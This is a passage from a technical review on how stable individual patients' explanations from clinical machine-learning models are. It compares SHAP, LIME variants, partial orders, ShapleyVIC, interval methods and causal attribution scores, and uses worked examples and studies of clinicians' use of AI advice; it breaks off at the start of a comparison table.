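Vos and colleagues argue that their Alzheimer's ranking is right as well as stable, because it agrees with earlier findings by Besga and colleagues (2015) in *Discrimination between Alzheimer's Disease and Late Onset Bipolar Disorder Using Multivariate Analysis*. Besga and colleagues compared patients with healthy controls one feature at a time. Five features differed most clearly, with *p*-values below 0.001: FAST (a staging scale for loss of everyday function), apathy, executive function, attention and memory. Four of these were in the top five from repeated trials, while only three were in the top five from ten-fold cross-validation.

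An advantage of one feature is weak evidence, and the comparison is not independent because the data came from the same research project. However, the samples do not match exactly. Besga and colleagues studied 26 controls and 37 patients with Alzheimer's disease, while Vos and colleagues list 34 controls and 14 patients.

The task was also easy because the FAST stage nearly restates the diagnosis. A clinician assigns it by judging how far the patient's abilities have declined. Both ordinary validation methods ranked the FAST stage first, as did the decision trees in Besga and colleagues' study. None of the seven blood markers differed significantly between patients and controls, so the "established biomarkers" that Vos and colleagues mention are clinical ratings and cognitive tests.

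Besga and colleagues' tests compare the averages of two groups, so even perfect agreement with their results would support only the group ranking. The tests cannot show which features matter most for one person.

### The reported run times

Vos and colleagues report that 400 repeated trials usually took less time than ordinary leave-one-subject-out validation. This is hard to explain, because their method trains up to 400 forests, while ordinary validation trains one per subject.

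| Dataset | Forests, leave-one-subject-out | Reported time | Forests, 400 trials per subject | Reported time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 15 minutes | 273,200 | 7.2 minutes |
| Diamonds, largest sample | 5,000 | 600 minutes | 2,000,000 | 38.4 minutes |
| Alzheimer's disease | 48 | 0.14 minutes | 19,200 | 6.1 minutes |

On the breast cancer data, leave-one-subject-out validation took about 1.3 seconds per forest. At that speed, 273,200 forests would take about 100 hours. Running ten at once on the ten-core server that Vos and colleagues describe would still take about ten hours.

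The reported time is consistent with 400 forests in total, at about 1.1 seconds each. The times for the diamonds data and most of the other datasets also fit a total of 400. If the breast cancer result came from only 400 forests, most of the 683 patients had at most one, which is far too few for a stable ranking for each patient. The Alzheimer's data are the exception. The repeated trials there took about 44 times as long as ordinary validation, so hundreds of forests per subject are plausible. Vos and colleagues have published their code, so counting the forests it trains would settle the question.

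### Averaging a patient's own attributions

The published method can remove a group ranking's dependence on one lucky or unlucky seed. A version for individual patients would have to average numbers that depend on the patient's own measurements:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of the training patients, choose a new seed, and train a model.
2. Compute the patient's SHAP values for that model, using the same reference population every time.
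3. Repeat this *B* times, keeping every run whether or not its prediction was right.
4. Average each feature's attributions, keep a record of their spread, and rank the features by the size of the average.

$$\bar\phi_i=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_i^{(b)}$$

Here φ*ᵢ*⁽ᵇ⁾ is the patient's attribution for feature *i* in refit *b*. In the ten-patient example, if the refits' coefficients varied around those of the original model, the averages would rank the marker first for the carrier and age first for the other nine patients. Each patient's ranking could then be repeatable even though rankings differ between patients.

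This version doesn't need the patient's outcome, so it would work for someone still on the ward. The hospital could train the *B* models once and reuse them for every new patient. Testing the method on past patients would take more computation, but ten-fold cross-validation with 400 refits per fold would need only 4,000 models for the breast cancer data instead of 273,200.

The averaged SHAP values explain the models' average prediction, as in any ensemble, so the hospital would have to use that average as its risk score. Otherwise the explanation would describe a different model from the one that triggered the alarm.

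The bootstrap samples include some of the variation between patients that new seeds leave out. The average still depends on the original cohort, but the spread between refits roughly indicates how much it might differ in another cohort.

Averaging also cannot create a clear order where the refits disagree. In the earlier example, two refits predicted the same risk, but for half of the patients, breathing rate and blood pressure had attributions of 4 and 1 in one refit and 1 and 4 in the other. If the two kinds of refit are equally common, both features average 2.5 for these patients. More refits would make the averages steadier but would not separate them, so the repeatable result is a tie.

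## What else steadies a patient's explanation or shows its uncertainty?

Averaging over refits targets the variation that comes from training, not from the explainer's own random sampling, and it can end in a tie. Other methods address these problems directly, some by removing a source of variation and others by reporting how large it is.

### Exact values for tree models

TreeSHAP, the exact algorithm that Lundberg and colleagues found for tree-based models, exploits the fact that a decision tree treats most feature combinations alike.

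Take one patient, one reference patient and one leaf, which is the end of a branch and holds a risk estimate *c*. A mixture of the two people's values reaches the leaf only if it meets every condition along the branch. Let *a* be the number of features for which only the patient meets the conditions, and *b* the number for which only the reference patient does. The mixture then reaches the leaf exactly when all of the *a* features are known and none of the *b* features is. Each of the *a* features gets the first amount below from this leaf, and each of the *b* features gets the second:

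$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad -c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

If neither person meets a condition on the path to a leaf, no mixture of the two reaches that leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. The algorithm adds up the leaves' contributions, averages over the reference patients, and combines the trees as the model does.

Suppose a tree predicts a 4% risk for patients with slow breathing, 10% for those with fast breathing and normal blood pressure, and 30% for those with fast breathing and low blood pressure. The patient has both fast breathing and low blood pressure, and the reference patient has neither.

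| Leaf | Risk | Respiratory rate | Blood pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow breathing | 4% | −4 | 0 |
| Fast breathing, normal pressure | 10% | +5 | −5 |
| Fast breathing, low pressure | 30% | +15 | +15 |
| Total | | +16 | +10 |

The total of 26 points is the difference between the two people's predictions. Computation time grows with the number of leaves and reference patients instead of doubling with every added feature, so an exact answer is practical for a model like eCARTv5.

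Two TreeSHAP runs on the same forest with the same reference patients give identical attributions, but drawing new reference patients or refitting the forest can change them. Another version of TreeSHAP needs no reference patients and instead fills in missing features using the share of training patients who went down each branch. The two versions can rank features differently, so a hospital should choose one and use it consistently.

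Other kinds of model usually need sampling, but some sampling methods are more efficient than others. Kernel SHAP estimates attributions by regression and usually samples very small and very large feature combinations most often. With 15 features, it draws combinations with one known feature four times as often as combinations with seven. Leverage-score sampling draws each combination in proportion to its potential influence on the regression, which means it draws every size equally often. This is meant to reduce the error for the same number of model runs.

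Compress-then-explain similarly reduces the reference population to a small set of real patients whose measurements together resemble the whole cohort's more closely than a random sample's would. K-means summaries were repeatable but often gave different attributions from the full data, so any compressed population is worth checking against the full cohort for a few patients.

### LIME without the random variations

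Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, removed the randomness from LIME with computer-aided diagnosis in mind. Their method replaces LIME's invented variations with real patients:

1. Start with every training patient as a separate cluster, and keep merging the two most similar clusters.
2. Stop where the next merge would join clusters that are much further apart than before. In all three of their datasets, this left two clusters.
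3. Find the training patient most similar to the new patient, and take that person's cluster.
4. Fit a linear regression to the cluster's members and report its coefficients.

Using real patients also avoids the impossible combinations of values that random variation can produce. Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and ordinary LIME ten times each for one randomly chosen test patient per dataset. The table gives the average Jaccard distance between runs, where 0 means every run selected the same features.

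| Dataset | Patients | LIME, random forest | LIME, neural network | DLIME, both models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 9% | 58% | 0 |
| Liver disease | 583 | 18% | 55% | 0 |
| Hepatitis | 80 | 16% | 39% | 0 |

No step involves chance, so the zeros follow from the design and are not evidence that the explanations are good. The hepatitis model had only 64 training patients, so splitting them into two clusters leaves at most 32 in the smaller one, which is very few for a regression that chooses among about 20 features.

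With two clusters, DLIME's explanations may also differ little between patients. The published algorithm calculates each cluster member's distance from the new patient, presumably to give closer members more weight, as LIME does. Without that weighting, all patients assigned to the same cluster would get the same coefficients.

A later paper by the same team, *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (Zafar and Khan, 2021), also tested whether the explanations were faithful, by measuring how closely each one resembled the coefficients of a logistic regression. DLIME or a tree-based variant matched or beat LIME on almost all of 12 datasets, half of them artificial. But a logistic regression has one set of coefficients for all patients, so a program that printed those coefficients for every patient would get a perfect score. Zafar and Khan acknowledge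 that they don't know which of several differing explanations is more accurate, and that the question remains open.

### How wide a neighbourhood?

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, point out that DLIME can describe the model badly in regions with few training patients. They kept LIME's random variations and instead tuned the kernel width, which sets how quickly a variation loses weight as it gets further from the patient. In their tests on a simple curve, a wider kernel gave more repeatable coefficients but a worse fit to the model.

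An invented temperature example shows how a wide neighbourhood can distort LIME's coefficients. Both fever and hypothermia are dangerous, so the model's risk score is the square of a patient's distance from the average temperature, measured in standard deviations. For a patient one standard deviation above average, the score rises at a rate of 2 per standard deviation. If LIME draws its variations from a normal distribution and the kernel width is *k*, its coefficient for this patient approaches 4/(*k* + 2) as the number of variations grows.

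| Kernel width | Coefficient, patient with fever | Coefficient, patient with hypothermia | Fit (*R*²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | −1.9 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.02 |

At the widest setting, temperature nearly disappears from both patients' explanations, although it is the only feature the model uses. The two explanations also become almost the same.

With OptiLIME, the user sets a minimum fit, such as an *R*² of 0.9, and the method searches for the widest neighbourhood that achieves it. Visani and colleagues demonstrated it on a model of death risk built from the same survey data as Lundberg and colleagues' mortality model. An extra year of age raised the model's risk score by 3.56 for a 65-year-old and by 0.79 for a 49-year-old. Reaching the same fit for the younger person required a narrower neighbourhood, which made the explanation less stable.

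The demonstration covers two people and doesn't compare their explanations with those from LIME's default width, so we can't tell how much the tuning improved stability. OptiLIME still samples at random, both during the search and in the final explanation. Its main benefit is that it shows the user scores for fit and stability for each patient, which would reveal that the explanation in the table's last row is useless.

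### Reporting only what good models agree on

None of the explainers above addresses model multiplicity. Averaging over refits does, but it always produces a complete ranking of the features, even where the refits order them differently.

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on artificial data with four features and explained one prediction. The first two features play interchangeable roles in the data and had equal values in this case, so neither should outrank the other.

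| Feature | Average attribution | Variance across networks | Consensus on rank (maximum 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₂ | 4.65 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| *x*₁ | 3.90 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| *x*₃ | 2.23 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| *x*₄ (irrelevant) | −0.15 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The average ranks *x*₂ first, with a high consensus score of 0.87. Four of the five networks produced that order, but the one that didn't was the second most accurate. The variances don't show how reliable the order is either. They are highest for *x*₁ and *x*₂, yet all five networks ranked both above *x*₃.

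Laberge and colleagues propose reporting an order only when every good model supports it. The user sets a tolerance, and a model counts as good if its error is within it. Features whose attributions differ in sign between good models drop out of the explanation. Among the rest, feature *i* ranks above feature *j* only if

$$|\phi_i(h)|\ \ge\ |\phi_j(h)|\quad\text{for every good model } h$$

The result is a partial order, a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked. Here it puts *x*₁ and *x*₂ above *x*₃ but does not rank *x*₁ and *x*₂ against each other. Laberge and colleagues proved that when the method ranks one feature above another, the averaged rankings do too, as long as the tolerance admits all the models in the average.

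The answer depends heavily on the tolerance. For linear models, Laberge and colleagues derived the exact range of an attribution over all good models. Their formula applies to the two blood tests from the discussion of retraining, which had coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2. The patient was one standard deviation above average on both. The table shows how far above the best model's error the tolerance can be set before some good model contradicts each statement.

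| Statement about this patient | Tests uncorrelated | Correlation of 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, the tests raise the score | 12.5% | 24% |
| The weaker test raises the score | 4% | 0.8% |
| The stronger test outranks the weaker | 0.5% | 0.05% |

When tests are correlated, a model can reverse their importance ranking even though its squared error is only 0.05% higher than the best model's, a difference too small for any hospital to reject the model over.

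The tolerance can also depend on the number of training patients. In this example, a tolerance of 4/*n* covers about two standard deviations of the variation between refits on new samples of *n* patients. For 500 patients that is 0.8%, well above the 0.05% at which the ranking fails. The partial order would then leave the two tests unranked, which is reasonable because the weaker one came first in 31% of refits.

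For random forests, Laberge and colleagues grow 1,000 trees and compute a SHAP attribution from each. The average of the *m* lowest values is the lowest attribution that any forest of at least *m* of these trees could give, and the average of the *m* highest is the highest. The tolerance determines *m*. This range shows how much the attribution depends on which trees the forest contains. It leaves out most of the effect of recruiting different patients, because all the trees come from one set of training patients.

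The paper's real examples concern house prices, incomes and criminal defendants. In a comparison of two defendants' risk scores, the best model gave race a positive attribution, but other models within 2% of its regularised error gave it a negative one. Age ranked first in all of them. These examples show that the method can separate firm statements from doubtful ones, but since none involves patients, they don't show how many firm statements would remain in a clinical model with 97 overlapping features.

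### A cloud of models for the cohort

The Shapley variable importance cloud (ShapleyVIC) also looks beyond the single best model, but it measures importance for the cohort. Ning, Ong and colleagues (2022), in *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning*, describe the procedure for logistic regression:

1. Fit the best model to the training patients.
2. Generate many random variations of its coefficients, and keep those whose error is at most 5% above the minimum.
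3. For each of about 350 such models, divide the reduction in prediction error among the features by the Shapley rule. This calculation uses patients' actual outcomes, unlike an average of SHAP values.
4. Pool the results as if each model were a separate study in a meta-analysis.
5. Report each feature's average importance, with a 95% interval for its importance in another good model.

Ning and colleagues applied this to 20,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III, using 21 features to predict death. Creatinine ranked 14th by SHAP in the best model and 13th on average across the 350 models. But in 19 of them it ranked in the top seven, and haemoglobin and a related blood measurement ranked lower than usual. An analyst who saw only the best model might have dropped creatinine as unimportant, even though other equally acceptable models depend on it.

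Ning and colleagues used the absolute values of scores for the 11 of 21 features that were strongly correlated with others, because they thought large negative scores were artefacts of the correlation. This may make useless features look useful, because if a feature's score varies around zero, its absolute values will still average above zero.

A follow-up study, *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2024), tested smaller samples using data on survival among 7,490 people in Singapore after cardiac arrest. With about 4,500 training patients, 13 of the 20 features had significant importance. Most of these findings held in random subsamples of 2,500 and 500 patients, although false positives became more likely. With 150 patients, the findings were no longer stable. Ordinary logistic regression did worse with 500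 patients, with only four features statistically significant.

The method also helped simplify the model. Race had no significant importance, and a nine-feature model without it had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.860 for an 11-feature model that included it. *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models* (2022) extends the approach beyond regression, which requires a new definition of "nearly optimal" for each type of model.

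ShapleyVIC doesn't show which features matter for one patient, but the models it collects could be used for this. A hospital could compute the patient's SHAP values in all 350 models and report only the feature orderings on which they agree, which would combine ShapleyVIC with the partial orders above. With Ning and colleagues' 5% tolerance, much of the ranking would probably be left undetermined. In the example with two correlated blood tests, models within a 5% tolerance don't establish even the direction of the stronger test's effect.

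### Treating related features as one

When good models agree on the total attribution for two correlated features but divide it differently, the explanation can report the total. Shapley's rule allows this because a group of features can count as a single player in the calculation. In a linear model, the group's attribution is the sum of its members' attributions.

For the two correlated blood tests, the sum varied far less between refits than the difference did. It is therefore reliable to say that the two tests together raised the risk, but close to a guess to say which one mattered more. Grouping features also suits repeated measurements, such as the hourly temperatures that LIME treated as separate features in the sepsis model.

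Yang and Liu (2026) recommend grouping correlated features in cancer models, for instance by combining genes into pathways and laboratory values into trends. Their paper, *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, is an opinion piece without experiments.

Grouping features also has drawbacks. If one member raises the risk by 3 points and another lowers it by 3, the group gets zero, and a clinician would miss both effects. A large group can outrank a single important measurement just because it has more members. The choice of groups also affects the scores. Three separate features each get a third of a three-way interaction, but if two of them form a group, the group gets half instead of two thirds.

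Analysts can define groups of features from medical knowledge or let a model learn them. *Explanation Beyond Individual Features* (2025) uses a method called FlexGPC to learn them. The method builds on instance-wise feature selection, in which a model picks the relevant features separately for each patient. These selections tend to be unstable. FlexGPC learns groups of features that recur across patients, and a neural network combines the groups differently for each person. In predicting death and the diagnoses at a patient's next admission from health records, FlexGPC was more accurate than the competing methods and selected features more consistently.

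Selecting a feature doesn't show how far it moved the risk or in which direction, as an attribution would. FlexGPC is also a prediction model itself, so it can't explain an alarm from a model that a hospital already uses. If refitting the model produced different groups, the explanation would change too, a problem that groups fixed in advance avoid.

### What an interval covers

An explanation can include an interval around each attribution to show how much it varies. Yang and Liu recommend bootstrapping such intervals for individual patients' SHAP values. But the term "bootstrap interval" is ambiguous, because an analyst could resample the reference patients and keep the model fixed, or resample the training patients and refit the model each time.

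The choice can matter a lot. The patient who breathes 28 times a minute had an attribution of 1.0 for respiratory rate, and drawing 100 reference patients at random made it vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose refitting the model makes it vary by another 0.3.

| Variation included in the 95% interval | 100 reference patients | 1,600 reference patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draw of reference patients | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
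| Draw of reference patients, and refits | 0.40 to 1.60 | 0.41 to 1.59 |

Using more reference patients narrows the first interval to almost nothing but barely affects the second. A clinician who saw "0.98 to 1.02" would reasonably think the number was settled, even though next month's model might give 0.6.

Separate intervals for each feature can also mislead about rankings. For the two correlated blood tests, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.3 ± 0.2 and 0.2 ± 0.2. Treating the two errors as independent would give 0.1 ± 0.28 for the difference. The correct interval is 0.1 ± 0.39, because a refit that gives one test more weight usually gives the other less. An interval for the difference, or the share of refits in which one feature outranks the other, directly shows how uncertain the ranking is.

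BayesLIME and BayesSHAP (Slack and colleagues, 2021) produce intervals without refitting the model. They replace the regression inside LIME or Kernel SHAP with a Bayesian one, which gives a range of plausible values for each attribution. They can also estimate how many more samples would narrow the range to a given width. However, Ketenci, Urteaga and colleagues (2024) note in *Variational Shapley Network* that intervals of this type mainly cover the error from random sampling. With enough samples they become very narrow, even if refitting the model would change the attributions.

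Ketenci and colleagues built a different kind of interval, which is wide when patients with similar values have had very different outcomes. Their neural network produces an expected contribution and a variance for each feature of each patient. The prediction is a baseline plus the sum of the expected contributions, and training penalises the network when those contributions depart from Shapley values. The variances and a constant for background noise add up to the total uncertainty about the outcome.

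Ketenci and colleagues tested the network on intensive-care patients, using 21 features to predict death. It was about as accurate as boosted trees, with areas under the precision–recall curve of 0.869 and 0.874. Mean arterial pressure and bilirubin had narrow intervals, while glucose and the concentration of supplied oxygen had wide ones. They suggest that glucose is uncertain because it can be high for many reasons that are not themselves fatal. For one patient whose death the network wrongly predicted, lactate had an especially wide interval, which might have prompted a doctor to look again.

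These intervals reflect how much outcomes vary, so they would stay about as wide with more training patients, while an interval based on refits would narrow. Even if one of these intervals is narrow, a retrained network might not give the same attribution. How the variance is divided among features also depends partly on the network's design, because the network estimates each feature's variance only from that feature and its expected contribution.

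The same network associated high creatinine with a lower risk of death. Ketenci and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since high creatinine is a sign of failing kidneys, and suspect that some other factor distorted the relationship. An interval shows only the spread around an attribution, so readers can't use it to detect this kind of error.

### Stable and wrong

The table compares how the methods handle four sources of variation. "Shows" means a method reports the variation without reducing it, and a dash means it does neither.

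| Method | Explainer's random draws | Choice of reference patients | Random seed in training | Choice of training patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TreeSHAP | Removes | – | – | – |
| Leverage-score sampling | Reduces | – | – | – |
| Compress-then-explain | – | Reduces | – | – |
| DLIME | Removes | Not used | – | – |
| OptiLIME | Reduces | Not used | – | – |
| Averaging over bootstrap refits | – | – | Reduces | Shows |
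| Partial orders | – | – | Shows | Shows in part |
| ShapleyVIC (cohort only) | – | – | – | Shows in part |
| Feature groups | – | – | Reduces | Reduces |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Shows | – | – | – |
| Variational Shapley network | – | – | – | – |
| The same list for every patient | Removes | Removes | Removes | Removes |

Only the last row removes all four. A program could give every patient in the ten-patient example the cohort's mean absolute attributions, 0.60 for age and 0.54 for the rare blood marker. Its reruns would always match, refitting would never change the list, and a correct interval for rerun variation would have zero width.

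The average squared error of any attribution has two parts:

$$\text{squared error}=\text{variance}+\text{bias}^2$$

Stability tests measure only how much an explanation varies, not how accurate it is. For the patient who carries the marker, the exact attribution is 2.7, so the fixed list is wrong by 2.16 every time. A SHAP estimate that varied around 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3 would fail a strict stability test, but its typical error would be about a seventh of the fixed list's.

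The fixed list puts the right feature first for the other nine patients, so it would score 90% on a test of average accuracy. LIME with a very wide neighbourhood moves towards such a list, and so does DLIME if it ignores distances within a cluster. To catch the problem, a test needs a correct answer that differs between patients. One such test replaces a feature with the reference patients' values and records how far the prediction moves. For the carrier, replacing the marker lowers the log-odds of death by 2.7 on average, and replacing age by 0.6.

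## When is a patient's explanation stable enough to act on?

How stable an explanation needs to be depends on what a clinician does with it. The first of seven questions in *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, is which decision a tool would change. "Predicts deterioration" is too vague an answer, because an alarm could lead staff to reassess the patient, order a test or arrange a transfer. Clinicians could also use an explanation shown beside the alarm in several ways.

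A doctor checking a prediction wants to know how the model used this patient's record. Suppose a loose sensor recorded a heart rate of 220, and most of the predicted risk comes from that reading. The doctor can then discount the alarm. A refitted model might have relied on other features, but that doesn't matter here, because the installed model raised the alarm. The explanation needs to be faithful to the installed model and to come out the same when the software recomputes it. The exact order of the features matters little, as long as the faulty reading is among those the doctor looks at.

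A doctor chooses the next test based on what is wrong with the patient, so the choice shouldn't change with which of many equally accurate models the hospital installed. It therefore matters whether the explanation stays stable when the model is refitted, including on new samples of patients. But a change in the feature ranking does no harm if the doctor would order the same test anyway.

Choosing a treatment requires a stable estimate of what the treatment would do for this patient. An attribution doesn't estimate a treatment's effect, however stable it is.

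### Counting actions instead of rankings

For tests, a hospital could measure how often two refits would lead to different actions. If *mₐ* of *B* refits lead to action *a*, the share of pairs that disagree is

$$D=1-\sum_a\frac{m_a(m_a-1)}{B(B-1)}$$

One illustrative measure of stability, not an established standard, is the share of pairs of refitted models that lead to different actions for the same patient. Suppose that 80 of 100 refits rank lactate first, which leads to a blood gas test, and 20 rank creatinine first, which leads to a kidney ultrasound. About 32% of pairs then disagree. With two possible actions, this is the same calculation as Miller and Blume's decision flip rate.

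The table adds two invented cases in which the ranking is a poor guide to action. A blood gas test can measure both lactate and blood pH, so it doesn't matter which of the two ranks first. In the last row, a doctor would test for infection if the patient's temperature raised the predicted risk, but not if it lowered the risk.

| Leading feature in 100 refits | Pairs with a different leading feature | Pairs with a different action |
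| --- | --- | --- |
| Lactate in 80, creatinine in 20 | 32% | 32% |
| Lactate in 45, blood pH in 35, creatinine in 20 | 64% | 32% |
| Temperature in all 100, raising the risk in 60 and lowering it in 40 | 0% | 48% |

A hundred refits give only a rough figure. If they are independent, the 95% interval around the 32% runs from about 23% to 42%.

Whether 32% is too high depends on how much harm or expense the wrong action would cause. If both tests are cheap and safe, the doctor can order both. It also depends on how much doctors disagree without the model. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, doctors with identical information about a patient prescribed widely different doses before they saw any AI advice. If two doctors would choose different tests for this patient 40% of the time, a model with a rate of 32% adds less arbitrariness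 than which doctor happens to be on duty. A low rate is not enough by itself, because a model that gave every patient the same recommendation would have a rate of zero.

### Choosing the next test

An ordinary attribution is a weak basis for choosing a test, because it covers only features the model already has. It can suggest which measurement to repeat, but not which missing one would be most informative. A system called iCARE addresses this second question by building a separate model for each patient:

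1. Compare the new patient with past patients on the features already known, and give more weight to the similar ones.
2. Train a logistic regression on the weighted past patients, using all the features.
3. Use SHAP to score each feature's importance in that model.
4. Recommend the highest-scoring feature that the new patient lacks.

When a new patient has no value yet for a feature, the feature's importance score has to come from the values of similar patients. This score is a group-level importance for that small group of similar patients.

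iCARE's developers tested it by hiding most of each test patient's features and leaving only the least informative ones. They then revealed the recommended feature and measured how well a logistic regression predicted the outcome. The comparison method recommended one feature for everybody, chosen by SHAP from an unweighted regression. They repeated the experiment 100 times.

In the most favourable artificial dataset, one hidden feature was informative for some patients and another for the rest. iCARE was 99.9% accurate on this dataset, compared with 68.9% for the single recommendation. In two artificial datasets without this difference between patients, it had no significant advantage. On real data about early diabetes, it improved accuracy and AUROC by 1.5–3.5%, depending on how many features were known at the start. On heart failure records, it brought no real benefit, and with four features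 it was significantly less accurate than the single recommendation.

The developers averaged accuracy over the 100 repeats but did not report how often the same patient got the same recommendation. In their diabetes results, when age, sex and obesity were known, iCARE recommended asking about frequent urination for 68% of patients and about excessive thirst for 32%. The developers read this as a sign that symptoms matter differently in different patients, but the percentages would be the same if every patient had a 68% chance of being asked about urination in any given run. Two runs would then disagree about a patient 44% of the time.

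The single recommendation for the whole cohort was itself unstable. It was excessive thirst in 75 of the 100 repeats, so it differed in at least 38% of pairs of repeats. This also suggests a simpler reason for iCARE's advantage, which is that frequent urination may be the better question for most people, and iCARE asked it more often. The comparisons did not include a rule that always asked about urination, which would have tested this.

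iCARE also needs past patients with complete records, and it works only if the features already known indicate which missing one would help. Its developers recommend checking on past cases whether personal recommendations improve accuracy before using them. The same runs could record each patient's recommendation, so measuring the disagreement rate would take almost no extra computation.

### Why a stable ranking does not justify a treatment

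A model's most stable features can be the worst ones to act on. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained 14 kinds of model to identify which of 233 patients were in remission after weight-loss surgery. The leading features by SHAP included HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, and the use of glucose-lowering tablets. But remission meant an HbA1c below 6.5% for at least three months after stopping all glucose-lowering drugs, so any accurate refit would rank these features highly. A patient who stopped the tablets to resemble those in remission would probably just end up with higher blood sugar.

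Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causes. They also planned to check whether the top-five lists of their three best models had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.60, which requires four shared features. Agreement between models can't distinguish causes from restatements of the outcome, because good models will use both. The best AUROC was 0.707 with only the features that Algeffari and colleagues classed as preoperative, compared with 0.889 with the full set. Even the smaller set included years since surgery, which nobody can know before the operation.

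A feature can also be a cause of illness and still be of little use for predicting who will benefit from a treatment. The table gives invented risks of death with and without a drug.

| Patient | Risk without the drug | Risk with the drug | Benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Younger, normal lactate | 10% | 9% | 1 point |
| Younger, high lactate | 15% | 7% | 8 points |
| Older, normal lactate | 30% | 29% | 1 point |
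| Older, high lactate | 35% | 27% | 8 points |

Without the drug, being older adds 20 points to the risk and high lactate adds only 5, so a model of risk would rank age first in nearly every refit. But the drug's benefit depends entirely on lactate. A doctor who used the risk ranking to decide whom to treat would give the drug to older patients. If the four groups are equally common, half of those patients would barely benefit.

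Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, short for Causal Attribution Score, separate these two questions. SHAP divides up the gap between a prediction and a reference prediction. Their score starts instead from the expected effect of an intervention on someone with features *x*:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(a_1)-Y(a_0)\mid X=x\,]$$

*Y*(*a*₁) is the outcome the person would have with the intervention, and *Y*(*a*₀) is the outcome without it. For several possible interventions, the method uses the Shapley rule to divide their joint effect among them. A related version, Feature-CAS, divides the estimated effect of a single intervention among the person's features, which shows what makes the effect larger or smaller for that person. In the invented table, Feature-CAS would rank lactate first.

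Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so the estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The intervention is well defined. "Give this drug at this dose" qualifies, but "lower the lactate" does not, because there are many ways to do it.
- A treated patient's recorded outcome is the one that this treatment produces (consistency).
- Among patients with the same recorded features, nothing else that affects the outcome also influenced who got the treatment (conditional exchangeability).
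- Every kind of patient had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated (positivity).
- The analysis specifies whether one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome.

Conditional exchangeability is the hardest assumption to defend with hospital records, because doctors base their decisions partly on what they see at the bedside, such as a patient's colour or confusion, and much of that is never recorded.

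Georgiades and Varnava applied Feature-CAS to two economic datasets. One concerned the effect of access to a workplace pension on the savings of 9,915 people. The other came from an experiment that offered some of its 5,099 unemployed participants a bonus for finding work. The rankings for predicting an outcome differed considerably from those for explaining differences in the effect of the pension or bonus. Having an individual retirement account ranked second for predicting savings but seventh for explaining differences in the pension's effect. Having exactly one dependant ranked 13th for predicting the length of unemployment but second for explaining differences in the bonus's effect. Feature-CAS identifies who responds differently to the bonus, but it doesn't show that acquiring a dependant would help anyone find work.

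Changing the question doesn't remove the instability. Georgiades and Varnava reran the analysis five times with new seeds and data splits, and each time estimated the bonus's effect for the same typical person. On a log scale, the effect averaged −0.155 (about 14% less time out of work), with a standard deviation of 0.120. If the estimates are normally distributed, about one in ten reruns would show the bonus lengthening this person's unemployment. The published intervals for the feature rankings don't include this variation between reruns.

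The method can also choose the wrong intervention even when its assumptions hold. In simulations with three interventions and known effects, it identified the most influential one for 80% of simulated people, compared with 76% for a ranking by average effects. Neither the simulations nor the economic data involved patients, so how often a clinical ranking would change remains unknown.

### What clinicians do with explanations

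Studies testing whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions have mostly found small or uncertain effects. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some cases, the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others, they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, an AI system's recommended doses, or those recommendations with a list of five important features.

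Doctors changed the amount of fluid they prescribed by an average of 90 ml per hour when they saw the AI recommendation alone, and by 85 ml per hour when it came with the feature list. Their doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, also changed by about the same amount with and without the list. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice, so asking clinicians whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it affects them.

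However, the list was an unusual kind of explanation. The system sorted patients into 750 groups and recommended doses for each group. The list gave the five features on which the patient was closest to the group's average, which shows why the patient belongs to the group but not why the group should get that dose. Some doctors said the features didn't seem physiologically plausible. A more relevant explanation might have influenced doctors more, for better or worse.

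Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians could use explanations to check AI predictions. They showed 457 US clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models. One of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the model had used. The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density.

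The table compares these results with two other studies. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the other, which compared the insulin doses eight clinicians chose for 40 cases with those of an expert panel.

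| Task | Without AI | AI advice | AI advice with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
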